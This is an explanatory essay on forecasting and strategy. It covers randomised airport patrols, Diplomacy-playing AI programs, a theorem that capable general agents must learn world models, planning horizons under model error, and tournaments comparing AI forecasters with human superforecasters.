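Security forces face a similar problem when they have too few people to guard every target. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program from Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California. It randomised the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the dog patrols in the terminals, giving more protection to more important targets. ARMOR's designers assumed that an attacker would watch the airport long enough to learn the probabilities, but wouldn't know in advance what the program would choose on a particular day.

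Suppose the police have one patrol for two terminals. An attack would do 3 units of harm at the larger terminal and 1 at the smaller, but none at the guarded terminal. If the patrol always guards the larger terminal, an attacker can do 1 unit of harm at the smaller. If it follows a rotation that the attacker can learn, the attacker can wait until the larger terminal is unguarded and do 3 units.

The best plan is to guard the larger terminal with probability ¾. An attack there then does 3 × ¼ = 0.75 units of harm on average, and an attack on the smaller one does 1 × ¾ = 0.75. Choosing by a fair coin toss would be worse, because an attack on the larger terminal would do 1.5 units on average.

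The police need a reasonable estimate of the harm at each terminal and a list of everything the attacker might do, but they don't need to know what the attacker wants, because the average harm is 0.75 either way. The calculation would not cover an attacker who found a third target. Attacks are also so rare that a year without one would be little evidence that the patrols had worked.

Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table* reports that Sandholm's company Strategy Robot applies game-theory methods from his laboratory to defence and intelligence.

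### A floor can be a loss

The police in this example still expect 0.75 units of harm from each attack. Under the minimax theorem, each side gets the best result it can guarantee, but that result may be bad. Poker avoids this problem because players take turns in the better seat, but in many contests the two sides don't start out equal.

In the board game Diplomacy, for example, players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them together. In a two-player version, France fights Austria. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that France often wins only about a third of games between programs of similar strength. If perfect players had the same results, the best strategy for France would still lose about twice as often as it won.

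The researchers trained a program called DORA on this version entirely through self-play. It averaged 78% against top human players after a correction for luck, and won more than half its games as France. But a second program, trained specifically to beat DORA, won at least 86% of their games, so DORA had learned to play better than people without getting close to a strategy that guaranteed the floor.

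Such a strategy is much harder to find than a way to beat one fixed program. The second program could look for DORA's weaknesses by practising against it as often as necessary. An opponent who could play only a few games would find this harder, but a program's record against people doesn't show how it would do against someone who had studied it closely.

### Diplomacy with seven players

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players. Only one can win outright, but players usually need to cooperate. One player's army can support another's attack, for example, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to guess each other's intentions from their moves.

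Bakhtin and colleagues used self-play to train another version of DORA for this game. Both this version and SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, did badly when the other six players had different habits. An equal share would be 14.3%, but DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, and SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA.

Even two versions of DORA from separate training runs couldn't work together well. Each scored only 3% to 8% when it played against six copies of the other. The researchers suggest that each run had settled on its own conventions, such as which army should attack and which should support it. Similarly, a driver can't safely choose a side of the road without knowing which side the others use.

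In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built Diplodocus, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. They first trained a network to imitate human play. Diplodocus predicts other players' moves by assuming that they look for profitable moves but mostly stay close to what the network would do, some more closely than others. It gives much less weight to what people usually do when it chooses its own moves.

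In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, the researchers tested four programs for 50 games each:

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with predictions of human moves | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but with some simulated players less tied to human habits | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best replies to the imitation network | 23% | 6 |
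| DORA | Self-play only | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so we can't conclude from the tournament that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to luck. In separate games against other AI players, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot had learned to expect terrible moves that the imitation network makes more often than people do.

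Forecasting people was therefore useful in Diplomacy in a way it hadn't been for Libratus. A poker player can ignore an opponent's habits and still guarantee a minimum expected result, but a Diplomacy player who does the same may miss the chance to cooperate, and no mixed strategy can guarantee that the others will help.

### Facing a better forecaster

A weaker party, such as people competing with an advanced AI, can benefit from choosing at random, because a better forecaster then can't know the choice in advance. In matching pennies, a player can do this by tossing a coin.

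The weaker party has to follow the device's result every time. A hider who gets three heads in a row and decides that the next coin should be tails becomes predictable again. The weaker party also has to keep each result secret until it is too late for the opponent to respond. Computers often produce "random" numbers by calculation, so an opponent who knew the program and its starting number could work out the whole sequence.

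Randomising helps only when a player has more than one reasonable choice. A chess player who tosses a coin to choose between a good move and a blunder will blunder half the time.

A chance device also can't make up for a lack of resources. Suppose the airport attacker gains a second team and can strike both terminals at once. If the patrol guards the larger terminal with probability *p*, the average harm is 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p*, which is lowest when *p* = 1. The police should now guard the larger terminal every day, even though the attacker can predict this. The average harm rises from 0.75 units to 1, and any random schedule would raise it further.

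## What a capable agent must be able to predict

An agent that can carry out many different instructions may need to know much more about how its surroundings respond to its actions than an agent with one fixed task. For example, a poker program can guarantee itself a minimum average result without forecasting its opponent, and a thermostat can keep a room warm without forecasting the weather.

### Robots without a map

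The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that even a versatile robot could do without such knowledge. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. He built each robot from independent parts that worked in parallel, each linking perception directly to action, with no central model of the robot's surroundings. One part might steer away from nearby obstacles while another heads for open space, and neither needs a map.

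Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot can check whether a door is open by looking at it, which is more reliable than using a stored description that may be out of date. Following the slogan amounts to running the whole robot on feedback. But looking shows only the present, so a robot choosing between two corridors can't see which is quicker until it has tried both.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that reliably reaches a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how likely its actions are to have each effect, even if nobody designed it to. This world model is the agent's estimate of how likely each next state is, given the present state and its action.

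### Goals and failure rates

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, such as "robot in the corridor, door closed". If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s*′ with some probability *P*. There is one such probability for every combination of state, action and next state.

A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps. Each step requires the agent to reach a particular state or take a particular action, either immediately, at the next moment or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, a good robot will look for the engineer.

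Richens and colleagues measure an agent by its failure rate, *d*, relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with *d* = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal of up to *n* steps. Apart from that, the theorem assumes almost nothing about how the agent works.

### Reading probabilities from choices

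An observer could infer the grower's probability of frost by changing the price of heating. A grower who would lose 100 to frost, and who heats at a price of 39 but not at 41, is acting as if the chance of frost is about 40%. Richens and colleagues use a similar method, but vary the goal instead of the price.

Suppose a robot works near a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. An observer who knows nothing about the door asks the robot to choose between two buttons. If it presses the green button, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times in the next ten pushes. If it presses the red button, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The robot has to choose before its first push. After that, it only has to keep returning to the door until it has pushed ten times.

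| *k* | Chance of success with green (at most *k*) | Chance of success with red (more than *k*) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Red |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect agent switches from red to green when *k* reaches 3. The observer can conclude that the door opens on about 26% to 35% of pushes, because otherwise 3 would be the wrong place to switch. If the robot had 100 pushes and switched at 30, the range would shrink to 29.6% to 30.6%. The observer can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

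An imperfect agent's choices reveal less about what it can predict. With a failure rate of 0.1, the robot still has to switch at *k* = 3, because pressing the wrong button at *k* = 2 would cut its chance of success from 62% to 38%. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

### How accurate the model must be

If *P̂* is the observer's estimate of a probability *P*, the theorem guarantees that

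|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*))].

Each push of the door takes two steps of the goal, one to reach the door and push it and one for the result. Pressing the button takes one more step, so a goal of 101 steps allows 50 pushes.

| True probability *P* | Failure rate *d* | Steps *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10,001 | 0.0075 |
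| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10,001 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,001 | 0.0015 |

Making the goals a hundred times longer cuts the largest error to a tenth. In the third row, the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If it does that well on every goal of up to 10,001 steps, it must still have learned the probability to within about two percentage points.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. In the fourth row, the possible error is larger than the event's probability, so the recovered model may leave the event out. Suppose the door has a 1% chance of jamming on each push. There is a 61% chance that it won't jam in 50 pushes, so a robot that thought jamming was impossible would still choose the better button for every value of *k*. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the true probability, the goals would need about 22,000 steps. This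 weakness matters if the rare event is a disaster, because failed goals all count equally in the theorem.

The model consists of probabilities, however accurate it becomes. If the door opens on half of all pushes, a better agent's estimate is closer to 50%, but even the best possible agent can't predict whether the next push will open it. The failure rate is therefore measured against the best that any agent could do, which may be far from certain success. The model amounts to an exact forecast only where an action always has the same effect, so that *P* is 0 or 1.

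### Goals that need no model

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if its goals all have to succeed on the next step. Suppose an agent has one press to turn on a lamp and must choose between two switches. It only has to know which switch is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the switches worked 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so an observer can't learn anything about the probabilities from what the agent does.

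The grower facing a possible frost also makes one decision at a time, but needs a probability because the choice is between a certain cost and an uncertain loss. The agent at the lamp only has to pick the action most likely to succeed.

An agent with one long-term goal can also manage without a full model of its environment. MuZero, for example, left out irrelevant details of the board. An agent can't do this if its next goal might concern any part of its environment.

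### Recovering a model in practice

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. Then they tried to recover the probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using a simpler version of the either-or goals. The table gives the average error.

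| Steps of experience | Goal length 10 | Goal length 50 | Goal length 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error throughout. Longer goals helped at first, but made little difference beyond a length of 50, probably because the method recovers what the agent has learned, including mistakes that longer goals can't correct.

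Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked reasonably well because the agents did well on average. But these agents already contained an explicit model, which they used to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but it did not test whether agents trained in other ways develop one.

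### Relaxing the assumptions

The theorem assumes the agent can see the full state of its environment and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which rules out fatal mistakes like the skydiver's.

An agent whose environment changes may need to know more. Suppose two warning lights always come on together because one triggers the other. A robot can reach its goals without knowing which light triggers the other, until someone disconnects one of them. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result, by two of them, that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned what causes what.

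*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random. A robot could toss a coin to choose between the green and red buttons. Since the two chances of success add up to 100%, it would have a 50% chance overall, which is at least half as good as the best choice. It could therefore have a failure rate of 0.5 or less on these goals while knowing nothing about the door. Cifuentes shows that a randomising agent with a failure rate below 0.5 must still have learned the probabilities, but its estimates may be less accurate. For *P* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

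For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also found much simpler goals that work. The observer can ask the robot to choose between the door opening on the next push and the door staying shut for several pushes in a row. A perfect agent would choose three failures (34%) over an opening (30%), but an opening over four failures (24%). From these two choices, the observer can work out that the door's chance of opening on each push is between 27.6% and 31.8%.

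The extension to agents with a limited view is harder to interpret. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first choice, such an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, since it has unlimited time to reach the right state. It only needs to know which outcome is more likely. But Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true states, so the agent can reach a goal without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, such an agent would need no model. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

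Richens and colleagues conclude that building an agent that can handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. They expect that where nobody can learn such a model in advance, agents will have to learn as they go, at the speed the world responds. This limit applies to agents that must do well at every goal of a given length. By contrast, a pinball player who can choose which shots to attempt can still do well on a mostly unpredictable table.

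### Does the agent use what it knows?

A critic could object that an observer might recover probabilities that the agent never uses. Suppose an agent has a huge table listing the right first action for every goal. For the sticky door, the table would list red for *k* = 0, 1 and 2, and green for every larger *k*. The table doesn't contain the figure of 30%, and the agent never calculates it, although an observer could.

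Richens and colleagues accept this point. They claim only that the agent's policy, the rule that turns situations and goals into actions, contains the information. They leave open whether the agent plans with it or knows it. The theorem establishes that filling in the table correctly requires information about the door. That information could come from a lot of trial and error instead of forecasts, so the theorem doesn't establish that every capable agent makes forecasts.

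Such a table is also impractical for an agent with limited memory. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so even short goals would need an enormous table. Storing the probabilities and working out each answer from them takes far less space. This makes it likely that a capable agent uses something like a model, but doesn't prove it. Examining the agent's internals can provide stronger evidence. If researchers alter the part of a network that seems to represent the state of a game, and the network then plays as if the game had changed, it is probably using that representation.

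Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term for many things, including simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can count as containing an implicit world model. By that broad usage, the table contains one too.

The 2025 theorem is still more informative than some earlier results with similar conclusions. According to the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that a controller that does the same thing in every state could count as a model under that theorem's definition. The statistician Leonard Savage and others showed that a consistent agent behaves as if it had certain beliefs and preferences. Those beliefs could be wrong about the world, whereas the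 2025 theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities to within a stated error.

### When a shorter plan is better

An agent that is still learning has only a rough model, so it may do better by planning less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that this can happen even if planning takes no time or effort.

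Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 8 now or walk down one of 20 corridors, each of which has a 50% chance of leading to a reward of 10. Each corridor is worth 5 on average, so the robot should take the 8. But the robot doesn't know the odds, and has tried each corridor only twice. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one corridor led to the reward both times. If the robot values each corridor at the average of its two tries, it will value that corridor at 10 and walk down it. It will then get 5 on average, while a robot that considered only the immediate reward would get 8.

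The long-range planner does worse because it searches many plans and picks the one that looks best, which is often one whose value it overestimates from its data. Statisticians call this overfitting. After 100 tries of each corridor, the best-looking one would probably have led to a reward about 59 times, and the robot would correctly take the 8. But if one corridor always led to a reward of 100, the short-sighted robot would never find it, because it ignores the corridors.

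Jiang and colleagues control how far ahead an agent plans with a discount factor, *g*. A reward *t* steps away counts for *gᵗ* of its full value, so the agent looks roughly 1/(1 − *g*) steps ahead. That is 2 steps if *g* is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.99. They then bound how much the agent loses compared with the best possible plan:

loss ≤ *R*(*G* − *g*) / [(1 − *G*)(1 − *g*)] + [2*R* / (1 − *g*)²] × √[ln(2*SAK*/*ε*) / (2*m*)].

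Here *G* is the discount factor used to measure the agent's actual success, *R* is the largest reward, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and *m* is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. *K* is the number of policies that are best for at least one set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and *g*. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − *ε*.

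The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it falls to zero as *g* rises to *G*. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with *g*, partly because *K* does. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 possible policies. If *g* is 0 and no rewards tie, only one of them can be best, whatever the model predicts. If *g* is close to 1, at least 256 can be best, so there are many more wrong policies the agent could choose because of errors in the model. More data shrinks the second term, so planning further ahead becomes worthwhile.

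Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of randomly generated problems. Planning further ahead always seemed to improve the result in the estimated model, but in the true environment the results improved at first and then got worse. The best planning horizon lengthened as the agent gathered more data. *POMRL* (2022) reports a similar shift when the number of observations per task increased from 5 to 50.

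A shorter horizon is a crude way to allow for an unreliable model. The robot at the corridors could instead track its uncertainty. If it began by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, two successes in two tries would raise its estimate only to 75%. It would then value the corridor at 7.5 and take the 8, without ignoring the future. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method between these two, in which the agent learns where its model is unreliable and plans less far ahead there.

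*HaM-World* (2026) found the same trade-off in an agent that replans after every step. On four control tasks, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. Extending it to 20 made planning 3.2 to 4.6 times slower and, on three of the tasks, lowered the agent's score by 9% to 86% compared with its usual horizon of 6.

Better predictions don't guarantee better plans either. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that an accurate model is necessary for success at many long goals, but not that it is sufficient. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst of the three for reaching distant goals. The more accurate model may have led the planner to commit to extreme actions, which the planner's scoring method didn't penalise until the end of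 the plan. But the versions also differed in how much of the recent past they used, and a comparison of three can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of accuracy.

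## Forecasting tournaments: people against AI systems

A robot can learn how often a sticky door opens by pushing it many times, but a particular election or war happens only once, so nobody can test a forecast of it by repeating it. Forecasting tournaments instead ask each entrant for probabilities on many different events and score those probabilities together. They provide the best evidence so far of how well people and AI systems can predict politics, business and conflict.

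### How a tournament works

A typical tournament has four stages:

1. The organisers write questions with a deadline and exact rules for deciding the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked whether OpenAI would file papers for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026.
2. Each entrant gives a probability. Some tournaments let entrants change it as news comes in.
3. After the deadline, the organisers look up what happened and score every forecast.
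4. They combine each entrant's scores over all the questions. They may also score a team, for example by taking the median of its members' probabilities.

Other questions have numeric answers, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. For these, entrants spread their probability over the possible answers.

The share of questions that a forecaster gets right means little by itself, because anyone can do well on easy questions. Tournaments therefore compare forecasters with one another, ideally on the same questions. Some use the Brier score. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which is also proper but punishes overconfidence more heavily. On a yes-or-no question, one forecaster's score against another is

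100 × ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two gave to what actually happened. If an event happens, a forecaster who said 70% scores about 15 points against one who said 60%.

Someone who says 99% instead of 90% gains about 10 points if the event happens and loses 230 if it doesn't, so the bolder forecast improves the expected score only when the true chance is above 96%. Some builders of AI forecasters limit this loss by capping their forecasters' probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, reports that 47% of the top 15 prizewinners in one survey capped theirs, compared with 29% of the lower half.

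### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts and more than 80,000 forecasts. Many questions had three possible answers, such as increase, decrease or stay about the same. On average, the experts did worse than they would have by giving every answer the same probability, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. Experts who applied one big idea to everything did worse than those who drew on several.

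Some people forecast much better than others. In 2011, Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers entered a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies with thousands of volunteers, and called the most accurate 2% superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues that compared them with ordinary forecasters. The superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as the others could 60 days ahead.

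That result concerns whether a forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen, which is different from calibration. Someone who gave 20% to every event that happened and 10% to every event that didn't would distinguish the two groups perfectly but be badly calibrated.

Working together also helped. In a two-year tournament, the researchers randomly assigned people either to bet in prediction markets or to state their probabilities in polls, as they explained in Scientific American. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the most accurate forecasts came from polling teams of up to 15 people and combining their answers with an algorithm that used each person's record.

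### Forecasts several years ahead

Most tournament questions close within a year. Tetlock has written that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier research fell towards chance about five years ahead. How quickly accuracy falls depends on the subject. In a later study, he and his colleagues checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy fell faster over time for the border forecasts.

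Superforecasters don't always outperform specialists either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to consider threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

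Large groups can be well calibrated in many fields. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million settled questions and contracts on four platforms, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the highest-stakes areas.

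### How an AI system makes a forecast

The simplest AI entrants are ordinary language models with a search tool and a set of instructions. In Metaculus's own bots, one program gathers recent news and passes a summary to the model. The model then has to write down:

1. how much time is left before the question closes;
2. what the answer would be if nothing changed;
3. a way the answer could turn out to be no;
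4. a way it could turn out to be yes;
5. a probability.

The instructions add that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly.

Specialised systems do more research and combine several forecasts. A system from the startup Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent and relevant information, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that adding good methods of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

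Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains why he changed his mind. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. He also reports that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident, misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

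AI forecasts are cheap and fast enough to use for much smaller decisions. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one AI service produces a forecast for a few dollars in ten minutes.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset questions" from records such as economic statistics and share prices, and "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

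In October 2025, superforecasters were ahead of GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101. A straight-line projection suggested the two would be level in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest and had a slightly better score than the superforecasters on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

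For Cassi, the test gave a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The result gives no reason to think they differ, but it doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the newer AI systems answered. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but appears not to have published any results by the start of December.

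Earlier claims of parity relied on questions that had already been resolved. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, reported a Brier score of 0.108 for its system and 0.111 for superforecasters on such questions. This kind of test can overstate an AI's skill if its searches turn up articles written after the event, which the researchers estimated affected 1.65% of their search results. They also ran a live test, but it covered only 64 markets, which they said was too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

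### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But several of its objections are sound. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while their usual method relies on discussion and revision. It also argues that many of the questions are unlike the ones clients ask. For example, the question of whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record counted as a market question, although a climate database could settle it.

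The company is also concerned that AI systems may copy market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench showed them the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they had seen, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. A copied price can still be a useful probability, but an AI that depends on one will be less help on a question that no market covers.

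Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market, partly by consulting the market's forecasts. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90%. Rates were cut, but one outcome can't show that 100% was a better forecast than 92%.

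In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* (2026), Hatch says Good Judgment would consider a contest fair if people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time, with the same information and scoring rules, and if there were enough questions for the results to be meaningful. Hatch says that no leading AI company has accepted the invitation to compete.

### FutureEval: ten professionals against ten bots

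Metaculus's FutureEval tournament already meets several of these conditions. In spring 2026, 173 AI forecasters, or bots, answered 297 questions. Ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of them, and the organisers hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. The organisers chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, to avoid picking bots that had merely been lucky on the 99. They then compared the combined forecasts of these ten bots with those of the Pros.

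| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 50% chance instead of 61%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the Pros' latest lead at 0.26 points a question, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcome 50.13% instead of 50%.

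The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, so a lead of this size would not be unusual if the teams were equally good. The p-value also implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be up to about 6 points in either direction. A modest advantage for people or for AI could easily have gone undetected.

Four of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, because the weaker ones lowered its score. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

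The spring results suggest that people and AI may have different strengths. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the rest, though the comparison included only 21 numerical questions, so this pattern could be luck.

The improvement came sooner than Metaculus had projected. In February, Metaculus (2026) said that AI systems might pass the Pros by mid-2027. However, that projection was for general-purpose models with standard instructions, which are weaker than the specialised bots. Hatch's objection that Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters still applies.

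### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. It releases new questions each week for about four months, and the forecasters whose probabilities stay closest to the right answers for longest earn the most points. In September 2026, an AI system won for the first time, and others came second and fifth, ahead of hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

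Winning a cup is weaker evidence than a close result in FutureEval. A cup has only about fifty questions, and with hundreds of entrants, some will do well by luck. In the spring, people took the first two places and one of Preseen's bots came third. Partway through the summer season, that bot was 40th, and only two of the people from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the best in the world.

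### Questions that tournaments rarely ask

A forecast of what will happen isn't always enough to choose an action, because the action may change the outcome. The grower's heaters don't affect the weather, so one probability of frost was enough to compare heating with not heating. But a government choosing between two policies needs a probability of success under each, and tournaments rarely test such conditional forecasts.

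Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse on them. Newer systems may have improved, but researchers the blog consulted thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a good conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing what to do. Suppose voters tend to remove the governing party during recessions, and those recessions then continue. The economy will often be weak after the opposition wins, even if the opposition did nothing to weaken it. A forecaster has to separate the effect of the election from the effect of the recession that preceded it.

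Nobody can rerun an election with a different winner to check the answer to a causal question. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect. Success in the game wouldn't guarantee success in politics, but the tests might show how much harder causal questions are than ordinary ones.

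### How much better can forecasts become?

AI systems reached roughly the level of the best human forecasters while still improving quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools (quoted in Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). They argue that most of the remaining error is irreducible and that people are already close to the limit.

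A good forecaster's score can't show whether a better score is possible. Suppose the best people give a 70% chance to each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. Their Brier score is 0.21. A better forecaster might be able to divide the events into 50 with a 90% chance and 50 with a 50% chance, which would cut the score to 0.17. If no available knowledge or reasoning could divide them, 0.21 is the best possible score. The 70% forecasts are calibrated in both cases.

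### Evidence from sport and films

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, 2026), Daniel Reeves disputes the optimistic view of AI forecasting and cites *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study he wrote with Goel and others. The study compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sporting events and films. The markets beat the models by only 3% to 6%. According to the researchers' summary on Messy Matters, also titled *Prediction Without Markets*, the Las Vegas betting market predicted American football scores 3% more accurately than a model with three parameters and 1% more accurately than a poll of fans. If large rewards for accuracy produce such small gains, perhaps the simpler methods already capture most of what can be predicted.

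Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sport is designed to be hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a game with an obvious winner. He also argued that 3% is less trivial than it sounds. Adding the teams' past results, which show how good they are, to a model that knew only which side was at home reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points. Using the market reduced it by another 0.4 points, half as much as the past results did.

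The 2010 study had tested part of his objection. When the researchers looked only at games between a winning team and a losing one, the typical error was 13.5 points for the model that used past results and 13.0 for the best market. So the market's advantage was still small when the teams were less evenly matched. But a league with a salary cap may have few truly one-sided games, and football is a poor guide to forecasting wars and elections.

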